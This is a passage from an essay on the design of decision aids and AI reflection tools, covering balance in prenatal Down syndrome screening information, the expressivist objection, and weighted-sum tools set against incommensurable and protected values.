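Critics often object that balance misleads people when one side has much better evidence. An aid that gave equal space to the case for smoking and the case for stopping would leave readers less well informed than a blunt warning would. The IPDAS reviewers reply that when the evidence shows high benefit and low risk, a different kind of tool should aim for informed uptake. They suggest calling it a "health promotion tool" and reserving "decision aid" for impartial tools. Clear labels stop people from mistaking encouragement for neutral information. But a chatbot may discuss smoking and a career move in the same conversation, so it would have to tell the user when it was switching between encouraging a choice and presenting the options impartially.

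Much of the objection also disappears if balance means giving each view weight in proportion to the evidence for it. Suppose the job-seeker thinks the new employer forbids remote work, but its published policy allows it. A balanced aid should correct them rather than present two views of the policy. No such evidence can show how much a partner's wishes should count against a raise, so there designers have to rely on completeness and an even tone.

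Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues raised a harder objection in 2013. Patients already have biases when they read a leaflet, so their decisions may be biased even if the leaflet is balanced. For instance, some doctors offered only surgery to men with low-risk prostate cancer, although the evidence showed that men who chose observation survived just as long. A leaflet for these men could put observation first to offset what they had heard. Defenders of balance answer that a complete and neutral account may counteract such biases, and that a decision aid can correct misconceptions in a separate section. According to the 2013 review, nobody has established whether balanced presentation is enough on its own.

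An AI could make this kind of correction more precisely than a leaflet, because it can ask what each person already believes. It can ask the prostate patient whether his doctor mentioned observation and, if not, explain the survival evidence. The same technique is riskier with values. An aid that automatically argued for whatever a job-seeker had left out could wrongly treat a settled priority as a bias, as Reflecti-Mate's measure of fixation could.

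## The dispute over prenatal screening decision aids

Designers of aids for prenatal screening also have difficulty telling a bias from a value. A pregnant woman may dread having a child with Down syndrome because she has thought hard about what she can manage, or because all she has heard about the condition is a list of medical problems. Disability-rights critics think such ignorance is common and screening information often adds to it. They also think an aid could meet every published standard of balance and still favor one side.

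Down syndrome results from an extra copy of chromosome 21. It causes learning disabilities and makes heart defects and some other illnesses more likely, though its effects vary widely. The first screening test, usually a blood test and an ultrasound scan, gives only a probability. A second step, non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT), analyses fetal DNA in the mother's blood. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Non-invasive prenatal testing* (2017) supported it for British women whose probability is at least 1 in 150. A definite answer requires an invasive test such as amniocentesis, which carries a small risk of miscarriage. Down syndrome has no cure, so a woman given a diagnosis can prepare for the child or end the pregnancy.

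A decision aid should explain these steps and help a woman decide whether she wants to start them. In *Decision aids that support decisions about prenatal testing for Down syndrome*, Leiva Portocarrero, Garvelink and colleagues (2015) found 20 publicly available aids from six countries and scored them against the 16 minimum standards IPDAS used at the time. The median score was 10, and no aid met all 16.

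| What the aid does | Aids, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Describes the disadvantages of each option | 10 |
| Describes the advantages of each option | 8 |
| Shows advantages and disadvantages in equal detail | 8 |
| Explains what usually happens next if the test detects the condition | 19 |
| Explains what happens next if it doesn't | 4 |
| Includes a worksheet to help women clarify their values | 8 |
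| Checks whether the reader has understood | 5 |

Most of these aids fell short of the field's ordinary standards. However, the aids date from 1996 to 2013, some predate the standards, and only one covered NIPT, so the scores may not apply to what women read today.

Even a perfect score wouldn't resolve the critics' objection. The standard on equal detail applies to the options of having the test or not, but not to the description of Down syndrome. An aid could therefore be completely fair about amniocentesis and still describe the condition only as a set of defects.

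### A list of medical problems

The introduction to Leiva Portocarrero and colleagues' article shows how easily this happens. It lists 13 problems associated with Down syndrome, from heart defects and hearing loss to depression and aggressive behaviour, then has one sentence saying that people with the condition can have fulfilling lives and relationships and that many parents continue the pregnancy. The researchers want better support for women and were writing for doctors. But a woman reading a leaflet with the same proportions would learn a lot about how her child might be ill and almost nothing about the child's everyday life.

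Families told the Nuffield Council on Bioethics that women who receive a prenatal diagnosis often want to know whether the child will go to school, make friends and get a job. The council found that leaflets written by individual hospitals tended to focus on medical problems and rarely mentioned the experiences of people with the condition. Many of the people it consulted thought the national booklets were balanced.

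Some of the best evidence that people describe a condition differently depending on their purpose comes from a 1992 article by Abby Lippman and Benjamin Wilfond, discussed in Asch's *Disability Equality and Prenatal Testing* (2003). They found that counsellors told parents who already had a child with Down syndrome or cystic fibrosis about play, schooling and relationships, but told pregnant women about medical complications. The difference may be kindly meant, since new parents need encouragement. Asch argues that both groups need the whole account, because the parents of a newborn also have to plan for hospital stays. A designer could apply this by giving both groups the same description, and would then have to justify any sentence that seemed unsuitable for one of them.

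*Down Syndrome in British Maternity Care* (Rutter, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of 280 mothers of children with Down syndrome born between 2019 and 2022. Only 41% thought the information they received around the diagnosis was balanced. About two thirds said they had heard too little about everyday family life, and nearly 60% too little about what people with the condition can do. But 42% also wanted more medical information. For many of these mothers, the problem was too little information of every kind, as well as a slant in what they received.

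Two charities recruited the mothers, all of whom had given birth to a child with Down syndrome. The survey didn't include women who ended a pregnancy after a diagnosis, who might have judged the same information differently. Most of the mothers learned of the diagnosis only after the birth, and the questions covered conversations with staff as well as written material, so the results don't show how mothers judged decision aids in particular.

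People with Down syndrome have also said what they think is missing. One told the Nuffield Council's interviewers that people's first thought is that the condition is "sad" and "scary". Another said they learn like everyone else but take longer. A third recommended meeting people with the condition and hearing their stories. This is good advice, but it is hard to follow in the few days between a test result and a decision.

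### "Risk" or "chance"

A relative or friend of someone with a genetic condition told the Nuffield Council that "risk", "bad news", "I'm sorry" and "abnormality" nudge women towards termination. A 1 in 150 risk and a 1 in 150 chance are the same probability, so the choice of word resembles equivalence framing. But "risk" also implies that the outcome is a harm, and whether it is a harm may be what a woman is trying to decide.

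British screening services now speak of "higher chance" results. The Nuffield Council also writes of the "chance" of Down syndrome but the "risk" of miscarriage. This wording also implies a judgment, since it treats miscarriage as a harm and leaves open whether Down syndrome is one. That seems right for an aid, because nearly everyone who wants a baby fears a miscarriage, while people disagree about Down syndrome. Still, a woman frightened by her result may find "chance" evasive. An aid can avoid both words by saying that of 150 women with this result, one is carrying a fetus with Down syndrome and 149 are not.

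The way an aid describes the test's accuracy can matter more than either word. The Nuffield Council warned that women who hear that NIPT is "99 per cent accurate" may take it for a definite diagnosis. Suppose the test detects 99% of affected pregnancies and wrongly flags 1% of the others. For a woman whose earlier result was 1 in 150, the probability that a positive result is correct is

$$\frac{0.99 \times \frac{1}{150}}{0.99 \times \frac{1}{150} + 0.01 \times \frac{149}{150}} \approx 40\%.$$

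The real test gives fewer false alarms than this, so the true figure is higher but still below 99%. An aid that omitted this figure could lead a woman to end a pregnancy she wanted to continue.

### When continuing looks like the exception

Critics say that the sequence from screening to diagnosis to a decision about termination makes each step look like the natural next one, so that a woman who stops partway seems to need a reason. The IPDAS standards may unintentionally add to this impression, because they call for aids to describe the steps "typically taken" after a positive result, and in England 87% of pregnancies with a confirmed diagnosis of Down syndrome in 2021 ended in termination.

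That figure is true, and some women will want it. But a woman can also read it as a sign of what she is supposed to do. A few of the mothers in Rutter and colleagues' survey recalled staff telling them that termination was the usual choice. An aid could give the figure to women who ask and explain that it shows what other women chose, not how they or the women who continued their pregnancies felt later.

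Professional guidance had the same gap. In 2017 the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists covered care after a diagnosis in a document about termination. The document had a section on continuing the pregnancy, but the College had no separate guidance on it. The Nuffield Council recommended renaming the document immediately and expanding that section.

In the survey, nearly all the women who were offered an invasive test understood that it was optional, but a third felt pressured to have it. Of the 112 who declined, 59 were offered it again, including 21 who were offered it at least four more times. Among 52 women who answered a question about pressure after a prenatal diagnosis, ten had felt pushed to end the pregnancy and none had felt pushed to continue it. One mother counted 15 offers of termination, the last one 20 minutes before her son was born.

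Most women felt that staff respected their decision to continue the pregnancy. A doctor who repeats an offer may only want to make sure the patient knows it still stands. But a neutral question can become pressure when it is repeated, even if each person asks only once. An aid that recorded the woman's answer and told her how to reopen the question herself would prevent much of this pressure.

### The message in the offer

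Better wording can't fully answer the objection that offering the test is itself an insult, which philosophers call the expressivist objection. It is part of a wider disability-rights critique that Erik Parens and Adrienne Asch set out in 2000. In *Disability Rights Critique of Prenatal Genetic Testing* (2003), they observe that preventing the births of children with disabilities seems self-evidently good to many people, but looks different in light of how society has treated people with disabilities. Magnusson (2025), in *Disability, Relational Equality, and the Expressivist Objection*, separates the claim that screening expresses a negative judgment from the claim that expressing it wrongs anyone.

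1. The main problem with having a disability is discrimination, not the disability itself.
2. Prenatal testing treats the disability as the problem, and prevents the birth of people who have it.
3. Using or offering the tests for this purpose therefore expresses the judgment that these people's lives are worth less, or that they should not have been born.
4. Expressing that judgment wrongs the people who now live with the disability.

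*Hostile environments* quotes the philosopher Susan Wendell, who describes the message as "we do not want any more like you". Asch adds that selection lets a single trait stand for a whole person, as prejudice does.

Opponents first dispute the claim about discrimination. Peter Singer points out that people who are paralysed below the waist couldn't go ice skating in even the best-designed society. Asch replies that a person can lack some abilities and still have plenty of worthwhile options. Neither side's account fully fits Down syndrome. The heart defects that can come with it are dangerous in any society, but whether an adult with Down syndrome has a job depends a good deal on employers.

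Allen Buchanan argues that prenatal testing need not insult people with disabilities. He says that a decision expresses a judgment only if nobody could be motivated to make it, or could rationally make it, without believing that judgment. A couple may end a pregnancy because they fear for their marriage or their other children, without thinking less of people with Down syndrome. Magnusson answers that people don't fully control what their acts convey. He borrows an example from Søren Holm, in which an artist burns a flag to comment on the decline of nationalism and onlookers reasonably see contempt for the country.

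Buchanan's reply works well for couples, whose reasons are private and varied. Asch largely agrees, and says her complaint is about professionals and institutions, not parents. It is harder to find an innocent explanation when a health service pays for a test to reduce the number of children who need expensive care. For this reason, as *Limits to the scope of non-invasive prenatal testing (NIPT)* explains, the widely supported view is that governments may offer screening only to help people make their own reproductive choices. The quality of the information therefore also affects whether screening is insulting. If a programme provides thorough information about termination but little about raising the child, people with Down syndrome have reason to doubt its stated aim.

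Buchanan also argues that we can devalue a disability because we value the people who have it, and that this insults them no more than cancer research insults cancer patients. *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction* makes a similar comparison with folic acid, which women take in pregnancy to prevent spinal defects, but concedes that folic acid helps a child who will be born either way, whereas selection means that a different child is born, or none.

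Others accept that screening conveys something hurtful but deny that it wrongs anyone. Timothy Murphy argues that people with disabilities can still study, travel and form relationships whatever other parents decide. Magnusson replies that citizens can have a complaint against the state without material harm. He gives the example of segregated washrooms, which would have been demeaning even if they had been equally good. He thinks the complaint must be weighed against parents' interests. He considers it strongest for conditions such as dwarfism, where he thinks most of the disadvantage comes from stigma and poor accommodation, and weakest for those such as Tay-Sachs disease, which cause a child to suffer and die young.

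This is a sensible way to limit the objection, though it leaves Down syndrome as an intermediate case. The objection then gives a government reason to be careful about how it offers the test, but not nearly enough reason to withdraw it. Asch, who supported abortion rights, didn't want the test withdrawn either. She wanted professionals to change what they told women.

### Whether the wording changes what women do

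There is little direct evidence on how the wording of decision aids affects screening uptake. Leiva Portocarrero and colleagues cite a review in which slightly more women had screening when they used decision aids. That could be because the aids favoured the test, or because women who understood it better were more willing to have it.

The format of information can affect how people perceive risk. *Preconception expanded carrier screening* reports an experiment in which people received information about a different test, one for 50 severe genetic disorders, either as text or as a video that closely followed the same script. The video group perceived the 1 in 600 risk of having an affected child as higher than the text group did. The researchers had tried to keep the video balanced by showing both children with one of the disorders before any signs appeared and teenagers who were completely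 dependent on care. Earlier studies have found conflicting evidence on whether people who perceive a higher risk are more likely to take a test.

How a health service offers screening may matter more than the text of a decision aid. *Reasons for accepting or declining Down syndrome screening in Dutch prospective mothers* reports on focus groups with 46 women in the Netherlands, where uptake was low by European standards. Dutch women had a "right not to know", which let them refuse even to hear about screening, and those aged 35 or under had to pay for the test. Younger women who declined found the price and the age limit reassuring, presumably because these suggested that nobody expected them to have the test. The women who declined also didn't think Down syndrome was severe enough to justify a termination, so attitudes may explain much of the low uptake.

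England could quickly test the wording of its screening booklet. At least 88% of eligible women there accept screening. At that rate, researchers would need about 4,400 women for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-percentage-point change in uptake. The booklet reaches roughly 700,000 women a year, so less than a week's bookings would be enough. The test would measure how much the wording affects women's decisions, but it wouldn't show which version was fairer.

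### Laws and guidance

The U.S. Congress responded with the *Prenatally and Postnatally Diagnosed Conditions Awareness Act* (2008), which lets the government fund organisations to collect and distribute current evidence on Down syndrome and other conditions. Organisations that take the money must give healthcare providers written information on the range of physical, developmental, educational and psychosocial outcomes. This requirement addresses the complaint about medical lists quite precisely. But the Act doesn't require the health secretary to fund the work or doctors to pass the information on.

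The Nuffield Council reported in 2017 that guidance for England called for balanced and accurate information about the conditions, and that under Scotland's protocol, staff were to discuss screening as an option rather than an inevitable part of care. The Royal College asked doctors to be non-directive and non-judgmental. These standards concern attitude more than vocabulary, so two doctors could both follow them while one says "chance" and the other says "risk". The council asked for compulsory training and for information developed with help from people with genetic conditions or their families.

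The council also wanted to limit testing itself, and recommended that NIPT generally not be used for less significant conditions or for traits such as sex. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a new report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics*, the philosopher Julian Savulescu called such limits "paternalism or social engineering". Asch had rejected limits of this kind years earlier for a nearly opposite reason. She thought that if there were an official list of conditions serious enough to test for, people with those conditions would learn from it exactly what society thought of them. She preferred to let parents test even for colour blindness, if a test ever existed. That would remove the list, but midwives would then have many more conditions to describe fairly in appointments that are already too short.

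### Whether good news steers people too

Critics of the reforms say that requiring positive information is also directive. The text of the 2008 Act partly supports them. It provides for peer support and a registry of families willing to adopt, and directs the government to favour partnerships between health professionals and disability advocates, but it never mentions ending a pregnancy. Defenders can reply that women hear about termination anyway, so the law only supplies what was missing. That is a reasonable defence of a law that adds to other sources, but it wouldn't justify leaving termination out of a decision aid that a woman might read on its own.

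The Nuffield Council accepted that an account containing only good news would be as unbalanced as one containing only bad news. The Progress Educational Trust complained in *ethics report on non invasive prenatal testing raises questions of its own* that the council's own press release had only two sentences on the benefits of the new test in more than 1,000 words.

Parents of children with Down syndrome don't all want a cheerful picture either. In *What Do Parents of Children with Down Syndrome Think*, Dutch parents said that society portrays the condition as either too negative or too optimistic, and one asked for "the reality", which is "very diverse". Some British mothers found staff almost too positive after the birth, when they were in shock. An aid could reflect that diversity by describing several families, including one that is struggling, and stating how common each situation is.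 This is better than pairing each mention of a heart defect with a happy photograph, but it requires good evidence about how families fare.

### Who gets asked

The Nuffield Council concluded that there is no consensus on what counts as balanced information, because the judgment depends on people's beliefs, values and experience. If so, whoever chooses the people to consult strongly influences the result.

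In Britain, Antenatal Results and Choices is the only support organisation for prenatal testing that the health service directs women to. It began in 1988 as a charity for people who had ended pregnancies after a diagnosis. In 2017 its peer supporters included women who had miscarried or ended a pregnancy but no parents of a disabled child, and it took some sponsorship from makers of non-invasive prenatal tests. The Nuffield Council found no evidence that its staff steered anyone towards termination, but suggested that it work more with parents who had continued their pregnancies. The Down's Syndrome Association, which supports people with the condition, also trains health professionals, and the council noted that some people may consider that training unbalanced.

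A case study for REF, Britain's assessment of university research, credits Louise Bryant, Jenny Hewison and Shenaz Ahmed with helping to develop the official English booklet. Bryant also sat on the Nuffield working group, which reported that many people found the booklet balanced. This overlap shows how small the circle of experts can be, though it doesn't make the finding wrong. The Down's Syndrome Association, which agreed to work with another charity on the official information, said that it had tried to get lived experience included and that not all stakeholders would agree on the content.

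The current IPDAS criteria suggest asking undecided patients whether an aid seems balanced, but this helps only partly here. Undecided pregnant women can say whether a leaflet pushes them toward a choice, but few have lived with someone who has Down syndrome, so most can't tell whether its description of family life is accurate. People with the condition and their families can judge its accuracy much better, but they may be poor judges of whether the leaflet would make a frightened woman feel guilty about ending her pregnancy. Women who have ended a pregnancy could help judge that, but they are the hardest group to recruit because many have told few people about it.

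## Weighing things people refuse to trade

Some prenatal screening aids include a worksheet to help women clarify their values. It might ask a woman to rate from 0 to 10 how much she wants to avoid a miscarriage and how much she wants to know about Down syndrome before the birth. Weighting tools also use ratings like these to calculate which option suits the user best. The calculation can show people what their priorities imply. But it treats a miscarriage and a piece of knowledge as amounts of the same thing, and some people will refuse to rate them that way.

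### How a weighting tool works

The user rates how much each attribute of the decision matters and scores each option on it. The tool then gives every option *a* a total,

$$V(a) = \sum_i w_i v_i(a), \qquad w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j},$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the importance rating of attribute *i*, *w<sub>i</sub>* is its share of all the ratings, and *v<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is the option's score. Political psychologists use the same sum to describe attitudes, but here the user supplies the weights and the tool ranks the options by their totals. A ranking comes close to a recommendation, though the designer can say that the user's own numbers produced it.

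Our job-seeker might fill in the tool like this.

| Attribute | Importance | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Relationship | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Friends nearby | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Weighted total | | 6.2 | 6.4 |

For moving, the tool computes (8 × 9 + 8 × 4 + 4 × 5) ÷ 20 = 6.2, so staying wins narrowly. The designer could have listed pay and promotion separately instead of work. If the job-seeker rated the importance of each at 6, and scored moving at 9 and staying at 4 on both, work would have 12 of the 24 importance points instead of 8 of 20, and moving would win by 6.7 to 6.0. If the designer had split only the relationship, into time together and the partner's happiness, and the job-seeker had rated the importance of each at 6, staying would have won by 6.7 to 5.8.

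A consistent user would divide the 8 points for work into two ratings that add up to 8. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether people do this. Their participants weighted three objectives, spelled out as three, four, five or six attributes, and gave significantly more weight to the objectives spelled out in more detail. This happened with several ways of asking for weights, though the effect was somewhat smaller when the researchers inferred the weights from people's judgments of whole options.

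*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* attributes the splitting bias to people giving everything on the list equal weight at first and then adjusting too little. Work starts with a third of the weight when it is one of three attributes, but if it is split into pay and promotion, they make up two of four attributes and together start with half. The paper's proposed method for estimating and correcting this bias assumes that people have underlying weights to recover.

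Weber and colleagues suggest that people give more weight to the detailed parts because those attributes come to mind more easily. If so, the extra weight isn't clearly an error, since Bond and colleagues found that people overlook about half of their own objectives until they see a list of them. A designer who can't tell which list gives the right weights could at least run the calculation with several groupings and tell the user if the ranking changes.

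In theory, the weight people give a factor should also increase with how much the options differ on it. But someone who rates the importance of salary at 8 out of 10 may be thinking of salary in general, not whether the jobs differ by $2,000 a year or $30,000. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the size of this difference and found that people adjusted their weights less than the theory requires. A tool should therefore ask how much the specific difference in salary matters, although even then people may not adjust enough.

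### What the sum assumes

In the first version of the job-seeker's table, work and the relationship have equal weights, so four more points for work exactly make up for a four-point loss on the relationship. In general, it takes *w<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>j</sub>* more points on attribute *j* to make up for losing one point on attribute *i*. Even if a user gives the relationship a hundred times the weight of work, a hundred more points for work make up for one point lost on the relationship. This method assumes commensurability, which means that one scale can measure both values, so enough of one makes up for a loss of the other. The tool includes no question about whether the user accepts this assumption.

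Many philosophers don't think that one of two options must be better than the other or the two must be equal. Joseph Raz argues against this by comparing a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out his reasoning, which Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument.

1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
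2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career still isn't better than the musical one.
4. So the original careers weren't equally good either, because an improvement to one of two equals would make it better than the other.

No weighted sum can reproduce this pattern, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. If a tool scored both careers 6.3, adding a dollar to the lawyer's salary would put the legal career ahead.

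Some philosophers reply that one career is better and we just don't know which. Others say that "better" is vague in the way "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. Chang accepts that neither career is better and that they aren't equal, but thinks they can still be compared. She thinks there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

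Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone who is comparable with Mozart because he is plainly less creative. Chang argues that a small difference between two sculptors can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. This reasoning is a little suspicious, because a similar argument would prove that nobody goes bald by losing one hair at a time. But it seems possible to say something about how the two men compare without ranking them.

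If the job-seeker just doesn't know which option is better, an aid should help them find out more. If moving and staying are on a par, more facts may not help, and they can choose either without making a mistake. Chang adds that they can create a reason to stick with one option by committing to it. An aid could ask whether a slightly higher salary would settle the choice. If it wouldn't, the options aren't tied, and the aid shouldn't call one better because it scores 0.2 higher.

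### Putting a price on a friend

Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines a billionaire offering her a million dollars to end her friendship with Eve. Raz holds that refusing such an offer, and resenting it, is part of being a friend. He thinks the refusal expresses a high regard for friendship and, by Chang's account, then asks what belief could lie behind it. The belief can't be that friendship is worth less than money, or the same. It can't be that friendship is worth more either, because then people would happily pay for friends, and they don't want to. Raz concludes that friends must believe the two can't be compared. In his view, someone who says money matters more to them than friends isn't mistaken but is incapable of having friends.

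Chang replies that a good friend could surely think the friendship worth more than a dollar. She adds that if someone had never wondered whether friendship and money are comparable, it would be very odd for their answer to a philosopher's question to determine whether they had ever had a friend. These objections seem right. Being unwilling to sell a friend is plausibly part of friendship, but holding a theory about comparability isn't. Weighting tools still have a problem, because their users must name a rate of exchange whatever theory they hold.

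Raz sees nothing wrong with moving away from a friend for a better-paid job. People have to fit both work and friendship into their lives, and they may strike their own balance between them. So our job-seeker could accept the offer without putting a price on their relationship. But a tool that asks "How much extra pay would make up for seeing your partner only at weekends?" turns an indirect exchange into a direct one of money for time together. The job-seeker may find that question insulting and still be willing to move, so it would be a mistake for the tool to treat a refusal to answer as a preference for staying.

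### Outrage at taboo tradeoffs

A taboo tradeoff exchanges something people hold sacred, such as a life, for something ordinary, such as money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager deciding whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant. In one version, saving Johnny would cost a million dollars that the hospital could spend on equipment and salaries. In the other, the only available liver could go to Johnny or to another sick boy, a tragic tradeoff between two sacred things. Robert decided either quickly or after long thought. Participants rated him on several 7-point scales, which the researchers combined into a measure of outrage.

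| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| A child's life or a million dollars | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| One child's life or another's | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Tetlock and colleagues write that with sacred values, "to compare is to destroy". In their study, people judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to save a boy's life. They thought him wiser for deliberating at length when the choice was between the boy and another child, but thought worse of him for it when the choice was between the boy and money. Even when he spent the money and saved the boy, they were more outraged if he had hesitated than if he had decided quickly.

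People also seem to want to make up for having considered such exchanges. In another experiment, the researchers asked politically active students to help campaign against a proposal to let people buy and sell adoption rights. Some students had first judged a list of taboo tradeoffs, including sales of votes and body parts. Among mainstream liberals, average willingness to help was 5.68 out of 7 after reading the list, compared with 4.35 for those who hadn't yet seen it. Among conservatives, the averages were 5.46 and 4.48. Reading the list did not make libertarians, who saw little wrong with most of the sales, more willing to help. Tetlock and colleagues call the increase moral cleansing, though they acknowledge that students may instead have concluded from the list that such proposals had serious support.

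These students judged hypothetical deals made by other people, so the results don't show how someone feels after an hour of pricing their own relationship. They do suggest that a long, careful conversation can be the wrong response to a taboo question. Designers of reflection aids tend to assume that more thought is better, but a user who believes a decent person would refuse at once may feel ashamed of going along with the exercise.

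Refusing to trade a value can also make a decision easier because it leaves less to work out, as Hanselmann and Tanner point out in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*. If the job-seeker has promised not to move this year and regards the promise as binding, they may have no dilemma until they use a tool that requires them to rate promises out of ten.

### How firm the refusals are

People's refusal to trade some values matters in practice to economists and psychologists who help governments make decisions. In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) use the title term for values that resist tradeoffs, particularly with money. They propose that these values come from rules about what a person may do, so people object to taking part in a transaction as well as to its results. For example, someone may refuse to buy shares in a company that destroys forests even if the purchase would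 not affect any forest.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) tested whether people mean it when they say that no benefit could justify an act. In interviews, 50 students judged 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or electing a politician who had made racist comments. In 57% of cases, they said the act was unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked them to imagine a benefit that would justify each act they had ruled out. They could do so for about half of these acts, but they withdrew only about 10% of their refusals.

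A later experiment produced a clearer change. The share of acts that people ruled out fell from 48% to 34% among acts for which the researchers had asked for counterexamples, and barely changed among the others (46% and 47%). However, most counterexamples traded like for like, such as a few species for many. Someone who would let two species die to save twenty has accepted a tragic tradeoff but hasn't agreed to sell a species for money.

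Refusals also weakened when the harm became unlikely. Baron and Leshner asked people about genetically engineered wheat that might cause harms such as deaths or extinctions. In some cases, people said they would accept no harm at all or would reject the wheat regardless. Even then, they approved it 43% of the time if the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. At a one in ten chance of harm, they approved it 7.5% of the time. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", but they also consider that people may treat one in ten million as zero.

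Describing the exchange differently can have a similar effect. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often go along with a taboo tradeoff when someone presents it as a routine or tragic one. Robert's decision, for example, could be described as a choice between lives, because the hospital could spend the million dollars on equipment that saves other patients. That description gives people information they need if the money would save lives, but misleads them if it would pay for a new lobby. An aid that told our job-seeker "this is really about security for both of you" would likewise need some reason to think the raise would go toward security.

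*Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post summarising some of Tetlock's other research, reports that about 90% of people opposed markets in organs and adoptions, and that about 60% still did after the researchers addressed their stated objections. So some refusals depend on beliefs about consequences and change when those beliefs do, but others don't depend on such beliefs, or at least not on the ones people mention.

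### Why make people weigh things at all

Baron and Leshner's best argument for weighting is that people make these tradeoffs anyway. Nobody can spend everything on saving lives or forests. A government that refuses to put a value on a child's life still has to set a vaccination budget, and if the budget is too small, some children will go unvaccinated. Those children are as real as Johnny, but nobody has to name them when setting the budget. Refusing to weigh things can therefore spare the decision-maker guilt while other people are harmed.

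This applies to couples too. The job-seeker may say that no salary could compare with the relationship, then stay in a job that keeps them at the office until nine every night. A weighting tool might show them that they have spent years trading evenings together for money, and that their partner has borne much of the loss.

Infinite values also create an arithmetical problem for public decisions. If researchers ask what a forest is worth and one respondent says its value is infinite, the average is infinite whatever everyone else says. If another respondent says the same about healthcare, the method can't rank the two. An individual using a reflection aid doesn't have this problem, because their answers aren't averaged with anyone else's. So the case for pressing people to name a price is much stronger for a survey that will set a budget than for a conversation about where to live.

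### Whether the question reveals a value or changes it

People who withdraw a refusal after thinking of a counterexample may have noticed that their rule was too general. Baron and Leshner compare this to someone who agrees that all apples are red and then remembers green ones. They regard values as judgments that people construct by thinking, and they want people to do this well. They suggest that challenging protected values could become "a kind of cognitive therapy" for unwarranted guilt. Tetlock and colleagues would expect the same questioning to damage some of the commitments being questioned.

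We can't tell from the experiments which of these accounts is right, because participants answered again in the same session. People may also have taken the request for counterexamples as a hint that a sensible person would be more flexible. A better test would be to ask people about their refusals again a few weeks later, and whether they were glad to have been challenged. Someone who had realized they were overstating their refusal should stick to the new answer, but someone who had merely given in might go back to the old one.

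*Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* reports that people with strong protected values about the environment were unaffected by whether a choice described gains or losses, while people with few such values were clearly affected. This doesn't prove that refusing to trade off these values caused the resistance to framing, but if it did, an aid that talked users out of their refusals would also make them easier to influence with its wording.

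### What people couldn't say about kidneys

Researchers who want AI to learn people's moral views often use a version of the weighting tool in reverse. They show people pairs of options, record their choices, and work out weights that would explain those choices. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about which of two patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in how long they had waited, how many years of life they stood to gain and how many dependents they had, among other things.

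Many participants said that assigning weights and adding them up best described what they were doing. When interviewers asked for the weights, though, they could say which features mattered more but not by how much. Their explanations also included views that a sum with fixed weights can't represent. One participant thought that having any dependents mattered but that two counted no more than one, because the suffering would be enormous either way. Others counted dependents only if they were young. Half the participants used a threshold or some other rule that made a feature's importance change with its size. A designer could allow for some of these views if people had a chance to explain them.

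Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interview. One had said that a patient's ability to work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then began to use it as a sign of quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty or a lack of confidence, and some wanted more information about the patients. A program that recorded only the final choice, such as "Patient A", would have missed all of this. The sample was small, though, and the researchers had chosen two of the three comparisons because earlier participants had found them hard.

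In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues gave language models similar choices. When people could flip a coin to choose between the patients, a substantial share did. The models rarely chose the coin, and when the researchers replaced it with answers such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", they rarely chose those either. Several models also based their choices on a single attribute. Two DeepSeek models always preferred the younger patient, whereas people sometimes chose an older one if the younger drank heavily and had had cancer.

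The researchers then trained four open-weight models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more. Training made the models express indecision more often, but more than 60% of their undecided answers came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. These are older models, and newer ones may do better. But a machine-learning method that used only the choices was about as accurate as the best of the four, which suggests that choices contain limited information about when people will hesitate. An aid should therefore ask users what they won't trade instead of trying to infer it from their choices.

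### Thresholds, vetoes and leaving it blank

A designer can keep the weighted sum for the things a user is willing to trade and handle the rest separately. With a threshold, the user sets a minimum and the tool drops any option that falls short. In symbols, it ranks only the options for which

$$v_k(a) \geq t_k$$

for every attribute *k* with a minimum *t<sub>k</sub>*. If our job-seeker requires at least 5 for the relationship, moving scores 4 and drops out, and it no longer matters whether the designer listed work as one attribute or two. With a minimum of 4, moving stays in and the headings matter again.

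Thresholds fit the way many people in the kidney interviews reasoned. They also match a view the philosopher James Griffin describes, that enough of one value can outrank any amount of another. But a tiny difference at the threshold can decide whether an option is considered at all. Someone who sets a minimum of four evenings together each week might happily accept three and a half in an otherwise perfect arrangement. The tool should therefore show which options it dropped and how narrowly they missed the threshold.

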